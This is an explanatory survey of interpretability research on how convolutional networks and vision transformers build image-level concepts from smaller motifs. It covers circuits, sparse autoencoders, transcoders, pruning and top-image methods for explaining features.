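# Image-Level Visual Concepts as Compositions of Smaller Motifs, and How Far Their Parts Explain Them

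## How vision models represent an image, and how concepts are found in them

A vision model is a neural network that converts an image's pixels, layer by layer, into numbers used for tasks such as naming the object or matching the picture to a caption. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, have found that individual numbers in these layers often rise when the picture contains one particular thing, such as a curve, a patch of fur, or a whole car.

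Suppose a detector in a vision model responds to cars. A collection of car pictures shows when its activation rises, but not which features the network uses to produce that activation, such as wheels below windows. A detector that needed only shiny metal above a grey road would have much the same top pictures, at least if they came from ordinary photographs. In *Zoom In*, an essay on tracing such detectors through a network's weights, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) remarked that the field lacked clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

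### Convolutional networks

Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth. The height and width correspond to places in the image, and each slice through the depth is a channel. The layer computes a channel by applying one small filter at every place with the same weights. The filter multiplies nearby values from the previous layer by its weights and adds them up, and a function called ReLU then replaces any negative total with zero. If a channel responds to wheels, its slice holds large numbers where there are wheels and small numbers or zeros elsewhere. Strictly speaking, a neuron is one channel at one place, but people often say "neuron" for the whole channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that activate chosen parts of a network, uses the notation layer[x, y, z] for a neuron and layer[:, :, z] for a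 channel.

Because each filter covers only a few neighbouring places, a neuron early in the network depends on a small square of pixels. That square is its receptive field. For a network with a single path from input to output, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its width in pixels as

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $k_l$ is the width of the filter at layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride at layer $i$, meaning how many places the filter moves at each step. Three layers of filters three places wide, with a stride of one, give a receptive field 7 pixels across. If the first of them moves two places at a time, the figure becomes 11. So the field grows with depth, and it grows faster once a layer skips places. A neuron with a 7-pixel field cannot detect a car in a normal photograph, since no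 car fits inside it.

The formula gives the largest region of the image that can affect a neuron. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that the pixels with real influence occupy only a fraction of this theoretical receptive field, and that their influence follows a bell curve, strongest at the centre. Still, the position where a neuron is active in a convolutional network is a decent guide to the part of the image it depends on.

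### Vision transformers

That guide is much less reliable in the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The model first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the "Base" size), and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The result is a patch token. The model also processes a class token, a vector that starts out the same for every image and doesn't correspond to any patch. By the last layer, the class token has to hold a summary of the image, because the classifier uses it to produce the answer.

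Every block of the transformer then does two things. A small network called an MLP processes each token separately, and attention mixes the tokens. All exchange of information between patches happens in the attention step, so it is worth seeing exactly what that step computes. Each token yields three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. With the tokens' queries, keys and values stacked as rows, the weights are

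$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)$$

where $D_h$ is the length of a query. The softmax makes each row of $A$ positive and makes it sum to one. Entry $A_{ij}$ is then the share that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and it is large when the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$. Token $i$ receives the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and the model adds this, after a further learned matrix, to what the token already held. (A layer runs several such operations side by side, called heads.)

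The sum runs over all tokens, regardless of distance. A token that began as a square of empty sky can therefore take in information from the token of a wheel on the far side of the image, and after another block or two it may hold much about the car and little about the sky.

Trained models use this freedom. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head gathers information, and found that in the lowest layers some heads cover most of the image while others cover only nearby areas. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found the same mixture in the low layers, but in the highest layers every head was global. They also measured which pixels affect the centre of each layer's grid. In a ResNet, a common convolutional network, this region widened gradually with depth, whereas in the transformer it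 changed from local to global about midway through the layers.

Raghu and colleagues found that even in the final block, a token's vector was still most similar to the patch it started from. They attribute the transformer's ability to preserve earlier content to the connections that add each step's output to the token instead of overwriting it. A late patch token's vector thus contains both local content and content from other tokens, and the position of an active feature alone cannot show which of the two is responsible. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) starts from this problem and argues that an active patch often merely accompanies the thing that makes the feature fire.

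### Features, motifs and image-level concepts

A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that responds to some property of the image. Olah and colleagues define a direction as a linear combination of neurons, meaning a weighted sum of the entries in the vector $x$ of activations at one place. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Features represent things at different scales. A motif is a small visual pattern that recurs across many images, such as a wheel, an eye or a fur texture. (A "circuit motif" is a separate idea, a recurring pattern of connections in a circuit.) An image-level concept is a feature that describes a whole object, scene or image, such as "car" or something as loosely defined as "despair".

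A feature has one value at every place in the image, so we can lay those values over the image to make an activation map. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses this map as a soft mask, multiplying each patch by the feature's activation there. For example, the mask for a yellow-flower feature leaves the flowers visible and darkens the rest.

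Researchers often need one number for a feature across the whole image, for example to rank a million photographs. This number is the whole-image activation, and there is no agreed way to compute it. One option is to read the feature's value at the class token. Lim and colleagues average the feature's value over patches to pick its top images, but count the patches where it exceeds a small threshold to determine which features an image contains. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool, from an overlapping team, that also offers a weighted average, which gives more weight to patches a language model was drawing on while it produced a given word.

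The way a feature's patch values are combined into one value for the image can change which feature looks stronger. Suppose one feature has a value of 10 on two of 196 patches, and another has a value of 0.5 on sixty. Their averages are close, about 0.10 and 0.15. But the first is twenty times stronger by peak value, and the second is thirty times stronger by number of active patches. A feature for small, sharply placed motifs and a feature for the general look of a scene will tend to differ in this way.

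### Why single neurons are a poor unit

The simplest way to look for concepts is to examine a network's neurons one at a time. This works for many neurons, but not for polysemantic ones, which respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, a convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet. *Feature Visualization* reported that images optimised to excite this unit, and to differ from one another, showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues list its triggers as cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the possibility that the unit detects some subtle visual property shared by cars and cats, because the optimised images contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

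This makes both kinds of explanation difficult. The top pictures don't share a single concept. Tracing the parts is also hard because, as Olah and colleagues point out, a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

They attribute such neurons to superposition, in which the network spreads a feature over several neurons that mainly represent other features, and so stores more features than it has neurons. This is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space of $n$ dimensions grows exponentially with $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. Features that share neurons interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays small as long as they seldom occur in the same image. In InceptionV1, car and dog features share neurons.

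Neurons can still be meaningful. *Feature Visualization* compared them with random directions in the same layer and found that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. It is hard to know which directions to pick.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, wide but only two layers deep, that learns a set of directions from the activations themselves. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) use in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, the encoder and decoder are

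$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector of one patch token, with $d$ entries. The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has $n$ rows, with $n$ far larger than $d$, and each row tests $x$ for one feature. The vector $f(x)$ lists the $n$ feature activations; the ReLU keeps them at zero or above. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that its feature contributes to the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$, and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

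$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, weighted by $\lambda$, so every active feature increases the loss. For scale, the SAE of Lim and colleagues (2024) turns vectors of 768 numbers into 49,152 features.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports how the penalty $\lambda$ affects SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. In CLIP's first layer, the SAE with the lightest penalty had about 598 active features per token and captured 98.7% of the variance in the activations. A penalty ten times heavier reduced these to about 57 features and 89.2%, making the description easier to read but less complete. The top images for CLIP's own units were mixtures, while SAE features picked out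 blond hair, land or water backgrounds, or writing in the picture.

The loss has no term for whether features mean anything to people or for how later layers use $x$. So an SAE could produce tidy features that are not the units the network computes with, and SAEs are known to fail in this way.

### Attribution, ablation and the insertion test

Three operations come up again and again once someone proposes an explanation for a feature.

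Attribution gives each input region or earlier feature a score for how much it contributed to a chosen activation. Some methods use gradients, which measure how much the activation would change if each input changed slightly, and others pass a quantity called relevance backwards from the activation to the pixels.

In an ablation, the researcher sets a feature to zero, runs the rest of the network and compares the output with the unedited run's output. Stevens and colleagues record the SAE's reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, before the edit and add it back afterward, so that this error isn't mistaken for an effect of the feature.

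An insertion test starts from a blank image, adds patches of the original in order of claimed importance, and measures the feature's activation as patches are added. If the ordering is right, the activation recovers early, which Han and colleagues measure by the area under the activation curve.

If ablating an SAE feature changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret. Lim and colleagues (2026) warn that several features may cover overlapping versions of one concept, so related features can still represent the concept after a researcher removes one. They therefore group related features and zero them together.

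### Simple features early, objects late

The Google Research post *Feature Visualization* (2017) described GoogLeNet as detecting edges first, then textures, patterns and parts of objects. A convolutional network would tend toward this order anyway, because its receptive field grows with depth. A transformer has no such constraint and could in principle build object features in its first block.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, checked whether transformers do. They took four pretrained models with the same 12-block design. One was trained on class labels, one on captions (CLIP), and two on images alone (DINOv2 and MAE). For each of the 768 neurons in a block's output, they used an automatic method, CLIP-Dissect, to find the images that activated the neuron most, out of about 113,000, and choose the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. They kept only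 neurons whose fit was above the average for their layer, about 310 to 330 per layer, and sorted the words into categories.

Colours were the main category in the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials appeared mainly in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different words per layer roughly doubled with depth, from under 100. Many early neurons shared the same word. In the first layer of the label-trained model, 19 neurons got the word "green". ResNet50 showed the same overall order. DINOv2 differed in places, with the number of concepts dipping across its early layers and jumping in the last.

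The trend seems reliable because it holds across such different training methods, but the labels are rough. Each neuron gets only one word, which describes a polysemantic neuron poorly, and the filter discards more than half of the neurons. The labels are also based entirely on top images, so they belong to the first of the two kinds of explanation. A late neuron labelled "elephant" may well take input from earlier neurons for grey, wrinkled texture and curved outlines, but checking this requires tracing the connections between them.

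## How a network builds an image-level concept from smaller motifs

If a car detector in a convolutional network relies on wheel and window detectors, the weights connecting it to them should reflect this. In 2020, Olah and colleagues based a research method on this idea. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. They argued that someone who knows what the connected features detect can often tell from the weights how the later feature works.

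### Ways of combining motifs

An invented detector with two inputs shows how parts can combine:

$$\text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.0 \times \text{wheels below} + 0.8 \times \text{windows above} - 1.2)$$

Each input is 1 if the part is present in that place and 0 if it isn't. Wheels alone give 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. Windows alone give 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which also becomes 0. Wheels and windows together give 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. The detector therefore computes a conjunction, meaning that every part is necessary.

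The threshold, the number subtracted at the end, determines how many parts the detector needs. With a threshold of 0.5, wheels alone would give 0.5 and windows alone 0.3, so either would be enough. A detector can also use weighted evidence, which falls between needing every part and needing only one: enough parts must be present, but no particular part is essential. Suppose a dog-head detector adds 1.0 each for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and subtracts 2.5. Any three of the four give 0.5, so the detector still works when the dog's mouth is shut and its tongue is hidden, but any two give an output of 0.

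Real activations are graded, which blurs these categories. If the wheel input were 2.0, the car detector would output 0.8 without any windows. So the detector can require both parts in ordinary photographs but still respond to one part when it is unusually prominent.

A convolutional filter has separate weights for each place it covers, so it can also depend on arrangement. Two more terms make the invented detector penalise misplaced parts:

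$$\text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.0 \times \text{wheels below} + 0.8 \times \text{windows above} - 0.5 \times \text{wheels above} - 0.5 \times \text{windows below} - 1.2)$$

A scrambled car, with its wheels above and its windows below, gives −0.5 − 0.5 − 1.2 = −2.2, so the output is 0. The first version would also output 0, because neither part is in a place with a positive weight. The negative weights only matter when some parts are in the right place and others aren't, as in a heap of scrapped cars with wheels and windows everywhere. The table adds a third version, which looks for wheels and windows anywhere in the image.

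| Image | Place ignored | Place counts, positive weights only | Place counts, with negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels below, no windows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Windows above, no wheels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Scrambled car | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both parts in both places | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Researchers call the effect of a negative weight "inhibition". It allows a unit to respond to the absence of something. For example, InceptionV1 has a unit that detects black-and-white regions. Its large weights are almost all negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour tends to switch it off.

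Finally, a detector can form a union over cases, responding to any of several alternatives, such as a dog's head seen from the left or from the right. The arithmetic is the same as for the car detector with the low threshold, but the inputs are different views of a whole head rather than parts of a head.

### Parts and kinds

A positive connection between two features in a network can link a part to a whole, such as wheels to cars, or a kind to a broader category, such as sports cars to cars. One wheel is weak evidence of a car, so a detector built from parts normally needs several of them in suitable places. A detector built from kinds is a union of its inputs and needs only one of them, because a sports car is already a car.

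Connections can also run from a broad category to a narrow one, such as from a feature for round fruit to a feature for Granny Smith apples. The broad feature can't identify the apple by itself, so it has to combine with something else, such as green colour, which is a property of the apple rather than a part of it. Other connections come from things that tend to be nearby, like rails under a train. An arrow in a circuit diagram means only that one feature affects another, so a person has to interpret the features at both ends to know which relation it stands for.

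### Cars and dog heads in InceptionV1

The best-known example of a concept built from parts is a car detector in mixed4c, a layer past the middle of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found that this unit uses features from the previous layers to detect windows at the top of the area its filter covers and wheels at the bottom. The invented detector above copies this arrangement. It is harder to tell from such a diagram whether the real unit needs both parts, because that also depends on its threshold and on how strongly wheels and windows activate their own detectors.

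A circuit for dog heads spans four layers and combines several of the other kinds. InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, whose labelled photographs include about a hundred breeds of dog, and it has many units for dogs. Over three layers it keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Within each pathway, a unit for a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step. Later units take positive input from both, so they respond to a dog's head facing either way.

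Olah and colleagues describe the result as having some properties of XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A second invented example shows why. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let each pathway subtract the other's evidence before the union:

$$\text{head} = \mathrm{ReLU}(l - r) + \mathrm{ReLU}(r - l)$$

The output is 1 if only one of the two is 1, and 0 if both are, because each pathway cancels the other. The real circuit is less strict, because parts of the head also influence the later detectors by more direct routes.

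Training produced separate pathways, which somewhat surprised Olah and colleagues because a network could recognise dogs with much less structure by looking for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout anywhere in the area. Even the union of the pathways depends on position. The areas in which the two kinds of head excite the later unit extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts end up at the same point.

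In mixed4c, the network has a unit that detects cars and little else, but the next layer has no such unit. That layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. This is the superposition described earlier, and it is a problem for inferring a concept's parts from its connections, because a strong positive weight runs from a car detector to a dog detector even though a car is neither a part of a dog nor a kind of dog.

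The evidence for these circuits is strongest for curve detectors, which are much simpler. A curve detector in the layer mixed3b takes its input mainly from smaller curve and line detectors in the layer before. The weights from a small curve detector of the same orientation form a 5 by 5 grid, with the positive ones along the curve. Small curve detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it at every point. Olah and colleagues tested the curve detectors with synthetic curves at many angles. They also set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, following their explanation, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

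They planned to test the dog-head circuit by editing its weights but had not yet done so. Their account of the car unit also rests on reading the weights and interpreting the units they connect.

### Pruning a network down to one feature

A drawing of the car circuit shows only three of the connections into the car unit, those from the detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies choosing those three, and how much of the car unit's behaviour would remain if the others were removed. They also pointed out that the drawing explains the car unit using detectors in the previous layer, but doesn't explain how those detectors work, such as how the network detects a wheel.

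Their method deletes connections and measures what happens to the feature. The unit of deletion is a kernel, the small grid of weights that links one channel to one channel in the next layer. The scoring rule they preferred is

$$S = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|$$

where $a_{h,w}$ is what the kernel contributes at one place in an $H$ by $W$ map, and the derivative is how quickly the feature's activation $f$ changes with that contribution. A kernel gets a high score if it contributes a lot and the feature depends on it. Hamblin and colleagues keep the kernels with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. They don't retrain the network, so whatever still works was there already. Then they compare the feature's activations before and after on 2,000 photographs.

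They applied this to four convolutional networks and to a version of AlexNet trained to have fewer strong connections. In that version, after half the kernels were removed, all 896 features of the last three convolutional layers still correlated above 0.99 with their original activations. With fewer kernels, some features survived with only 0.1% of their kernels while others degraded quickly, so a small diagram can describe some features accurately but not others.

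One AlexNet feature had 12,864 kernels leading into it, and 13 of them were enough to reproduce its activations closely. The thickest connections in the resulting diagram detect a magenta dot to the right of the centre of the feature's receptive field. An image optimised to excite the same feature looks far more complicated, and someone who saw only that image could easily have thought the feature's function was more complex.

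Hamblin and colleagues also pruned a network to preserve a feature's response to particular images. They studied an AlexNet feature that responds to concentric circles by showing it quarter-circle arcs of different sizes at different angles. A subcircuit pruned to preserve the response to one arc still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. Two subcircuits for different angles shared less than 10% of their combined kernels. The circle detector is therefore composed of largely separate arc detectors. It also has inhibitory parts. Right-angled corners gave negative values at every angle and size, and subcircuits pruned for corners preserved this inhibition, which helps the feature distinguish circles from squares.

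The same pruning technique can test whether a feature that responds to two different things detects a property they share. Another AlexNet feature responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If both responses depended on one visual property, a subcircuit pruned to preserve the response to terriers should also preserve the response to cylinders. It did so only while many kernels remained. With further pruning, the response to cylinders deteriorated first, while in the subcircuit for cylinders, the response to terriers did. The two subcircuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer but diverged in later layers. In a control, pruning for two random mixtures of both categories produced nearly the same subcircuit each time.

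Unlike reading weights, these experiments intervene on the network. They show that the remaining kernels are enough to reproduce a feature's activations on the images tested, but they don't rule out that another set of kernels would have done as well.

### Feature circuits in vision transformers

Tracing parts is harder in a vision transformer. Attention can carry information between any two patches, and an image has hundreds of patches, whereas the sentences in most studies of language-model circuits have only a handful of words. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) simplifies the problem by leaving most of the model's components out of the circuit diagram. It works on the residual stream, the vector each token carries through the model, to which every block adds its output. The team trained a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature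 activations and sets the rest to zero, on this vector at every layer of three models: a vision transformer trained on class labels, CLIP and DINOv2. People then labelled 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all.

The diagram has a node for each feature in each layer, with the feature's activation averaged over all tokens. The importance of a connection from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

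$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\, \nabla_u d \;\, (u - u')$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for a class relative to its average score for all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Read from right to left, the formula multiplies how far $u$ is above its median by how quickly $d$ changes with $u$ and how quickly the class score changes with $d$. The product estimates how much of the score depends on $u$ through $d$. To build a circuit, the method picks the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer with the most important connections to them, and so on back to the start. If $m$ is instead the activation of a single feature, the same procedure finds what that feature is made from.

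The team traced how the label-trained model builds a feature that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in the first layer combine into a line detector, and line detectors combine into a curve detector. That curve detector then combines with other line and curve detectors to form the upper-half feature. Olah and colleagues had found much the same sequence in InceptionV1, which has no attention and is otherwise quite different from a transformer.

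Transformers also need a way to represent arrangement, since attention has no filter with a top and a bottom. They seem to do this partly through features for position. In early layers, some features respond to a particular row, column or patch, whatever the image shows there, and together they cover the whole image. Narrower position features combine into broader ones, which help activate a feature for the left side of an object. In another circuit, a feature for the bottom of the image and a feature for objects both feed a feature for the background at the bottom.

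For whole objects, the diagrams often show simple features combining into more specific ones, as expected. In a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers mostly contain features for green. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, for round fruit by layer 8, and for Granny Smith apples in layer 9. In a picture of a tabby cat, features for whiskers and an eye in layer 8 feed into one for a cat's face in layer 9, and fur and stripes help form a tabby feature in layer 10. Dorszewski and colleagues found the same order, from colours and textures to objects, in single neurons, and the diagrams also show how the features connect.

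However, much of a circuit like the one for the apple carries existing features forward more than it builds new ones. Most of its strongest connections join features that point in nearly the same direction in successive layers. The step from layer 8 to layer 9, where the Granny Smith feature appears, is an exception, but the SAE's reconstruction error seems to play a large part in producing the new feature there. This error is whatever the labelled features fail to capture, so the diagram is least complete at the step that combines colour and shape into the apple feature.

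The team found one step, from layer 3 to layer 4, that looks more like two features combining. They measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two features in layer 3 had similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a feature in layer 4, and their combination had a similarity of 0.62. This is modest evidence, because the best single feature in layer 3 reached 0.68.

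The team tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. When they kept a circuit's features and set all the others to their median values, the circuits recovered 94% of the class score in the label-trained model, 85% in DINOv2 and 82% in CLIP, compared with 27 to 30% for random circuits. These figures are averages over circuits ranging from no features to every feature, so they aren't the scores of the diagrams with three features per layer. Removing the circuit and keeping the rest destroyed over 99% of the score, but this test is less informative because removing random features also destroyed 78 to 90%.

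In a third test, the team ablated the circuit's features in one layer and measured its features in later layers. The later features lost about 54% of their activation on average, compared with 31 to 36% for random circuits. So earlier features in a circuit do affect later ones. But because the test removes all of the circuit's features in a layer at once, it doesn't establish that the whiskers in particular help to produce the cat's face.

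The team tested single features only when looking for unwanted ones. In the circuit for "freight car", a late feature takes input from features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti isn't part of a freight car, though freight cars in ImageNet often have it. The team removed one unwanted feature for each of seven such classes. The model became better at telling real members of the class from images that contained only the unwanted thing. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. The graffiti feature therefore contributes to the model's answer, which matches the diagram.

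Averaging over tokens removes information about where each feature was active. The diagram can include a feature for "left side of an object", but it can't directly show that wheels have to be below windows. The method also leaves out a term for higher-order interactions between features, so effects that appear only when several motifs occur together are hard to see in the diagram.

Circuits also differ from image to image. When the team compared circuits for two images of the same class, the circuits shared more features in the later layers than in the early ones. Different motifs can apparently lead to the same concept, a large-scale example of a union over cases. A circuit averaged over a whole class mixes these routes together. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) addresses a similar problem. It argues that a single circuit built from several examples merges whatever the examples have in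 common, so it finds a separate circuit for each concept in an image.

### Circuits from the weights of a transcoder

All the transformer circuits described so far start from particular images. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, set out to find which concepts a model connects in general, much as Olah and colleagues did by reading InceptionV1's weights. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a network that learns to imitate the computation of a transformer's MLPs, whereas an SAE rewrites the activations of one layer. The transcoder turns the input of each layer's MLP into a few active features and uses them to predict the output of that MLP and all later ones.

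Each feature in a transcoder has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to each later layer. The connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l \in L_{st}} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

where $L_{st}$ is the set of layers between them. The sum is everything $s$ adds along the way, and the angle brackets measure how well it matches what activates $t$. Some features that are almost never active together still have large weights between them, because so many features share the same residual stream. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by how often both features are active. They call the result a global concept circuit and describe it as independent of the input. That is true of the weights themselves, but the correction depends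 on which images they use to count co-activations.

To check the global circuits, they took 50 ImageNet classes, found the ten most important concepts for each, and replaced those concepts' activations with the average. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Concepts replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
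| Top ten by corrected weights | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Top ten by raw weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation only | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The corrected weights identify more important concepts than the other selection methods do, most clearly in CLIP. For DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, the difference from random concepts is only 11 percentage points. Replacing random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, so small differences in this table deserve caution. As with the residual replacement model, the ablation removes concepts as a group and measures the answer, so it does not test individual connections.

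Chen and colleagues also build circuits for single images, using gradients and summing each feature's connections over all tokens. For a school bus, the circuit in CLIP goes from features such as "blue" and "grid" to wheels and windows, and then to "working vehicle" and "school bus". The wheels and windows are parts of the bus, while "working vehicle" is a broader category. American school buses are yellow, so "blue" presumably doesn't describe the bus's colour. Across 50 classes, these circuits preserved more of the models' behaviour than SAE circuits with the same number of features and the same sparsity.

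A test on bird images more directly supports the idea that features for an object can be separated from features for its surroundings. In the dataset, waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land, so classifiers learn to rely on the background. Chen and colleagues built one circuit from training images with water behind the bird and another from images with land. Features in both circuits should represent the bird, while those in only one should represent the background, so they replaced the background features with their average values. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 0.98 to 0.95. Removing the same number of random active features instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 0.22.

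They also compared how strongly a concept affects a class with how often the two occur together. In the supervised ViT, graffiti had a large weight for "freight car" but rarely appeared in a wider collection of freight-car images. Other concepts appeared often but had small weights, perhaps because many classes share them. Counting what appears in images of a class would therefore have missed the graffiti and included concepts that have little effect on it. The residual replacement model had found the same link between graffiti and freight cars, but earlier researchers had already reported it, so neither method discovered it without a known answer to check against.

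The comparison between models relies much more on inspection. Chen and colleagues added up the connection weights between each pair of layers. CLIP had dense connections among its deep layers and relatively weak ones in the middle. DINO's strongest connections were in the shallow and middle layers, where features for colours and textures are common. In the supervised ViT, most connections joined adjacent layers, and a "cat" concept already appeared in layer 8. The team links these patterns to what each model is good at, for example DINO's strength in tasks that need an answer for every part of the image. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by altering the connections to see whether these abilities changed.

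*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested how well a transcoder stands in for the real model by substituting its output for that of the MLPs in a ViT-B/32, a model that uses patches 32 pixels wide. Performance stayed close to the original when the transcoder replaced only late layers, but deteriorated when it replaced all layers for all tokens. The processing of patches in the early layers was the hardest to replace. Colours, textures and edges begin to combine in those layers, so a transcoder circuit is probably less reliable for the smallest motifs than for objects. Chen and colleagues add that their method captures attention only indirectly and that their global graphs aren't fully causal.

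### Well-tested circuits without labels

Researchers have tested single connections directly in transformers, but the resulting circuits contain no visual motifs. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and the connections carry the output of one node to another. The study pairs each photograph with a copy in which an image-editing model has removed the object and filled in the background. Its method, Vi-CD, takes one connection at a time and replaces what it carries for the original photograph with what it carries for the copy. If the class score hardly changes, the connection isn't needed.

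In a ViT trained on labels, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the class being studied. The best gradient-based method tested needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. Feature circuits also use gradients to estimate the importance of connections, which is some reason for caution about them, although the residual replacement model corrects its gradients for noise.

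The team also found circuits for a known weakness of CLIP, which often labels an object with a word written on the picture. Suppressing such a circuit cut the rate at which large printed words caused errors from 39.1% to 2.8%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about one point. Suppressing random circuits of the same size had no such effect.

Żukowska and colleagues can therefore tell which connections are enough for the model to recognise a corgi, but not whether any of them carries information about ears or short legs. The circuits for two breeds of corgi share many more connections with each other than either shares with the circuit for a revolver, and the revolver's circuit is most similar to those for rifles. This overlap could come from a common "dog" or "gun" feature that feeds the narrower classes, or equally from shared parts such as fur or barrels.

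Running the method on different sets of photographs for the same class gave circuits that overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the model. If two routes carry the same information, the method can delete either one and the model still recognises the object. They suggest thinking of a range of plausible circuits for each class instead of a single true one.

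## Explaining a concept by the images and regions where it is active

A researcher can also explain a feature without tracing any of its connections, by collecting the images in which it is active and working out what they have in common. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large set of images and record the feature's activation at every place in each image.
2. Reduce each activation map to a whole-image activation and rank the images by it.
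3. Take the images at the top and mark the regions where the feature is most active, usually with a heatmap.
4. Name what the marked regions share.

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, can now do the last step. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), such a model receives a neuron's top 20 images out of 50,000, with heatmaps, and classifies the neuron as responding to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model writes one sentence about at most five top examples, then checks it against other examples, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the sentence fits most of the active examples and few of the others. In early results, adding heatmaps typically raised the score by about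 0.2, so it helps to show where in each picture the feature is active.

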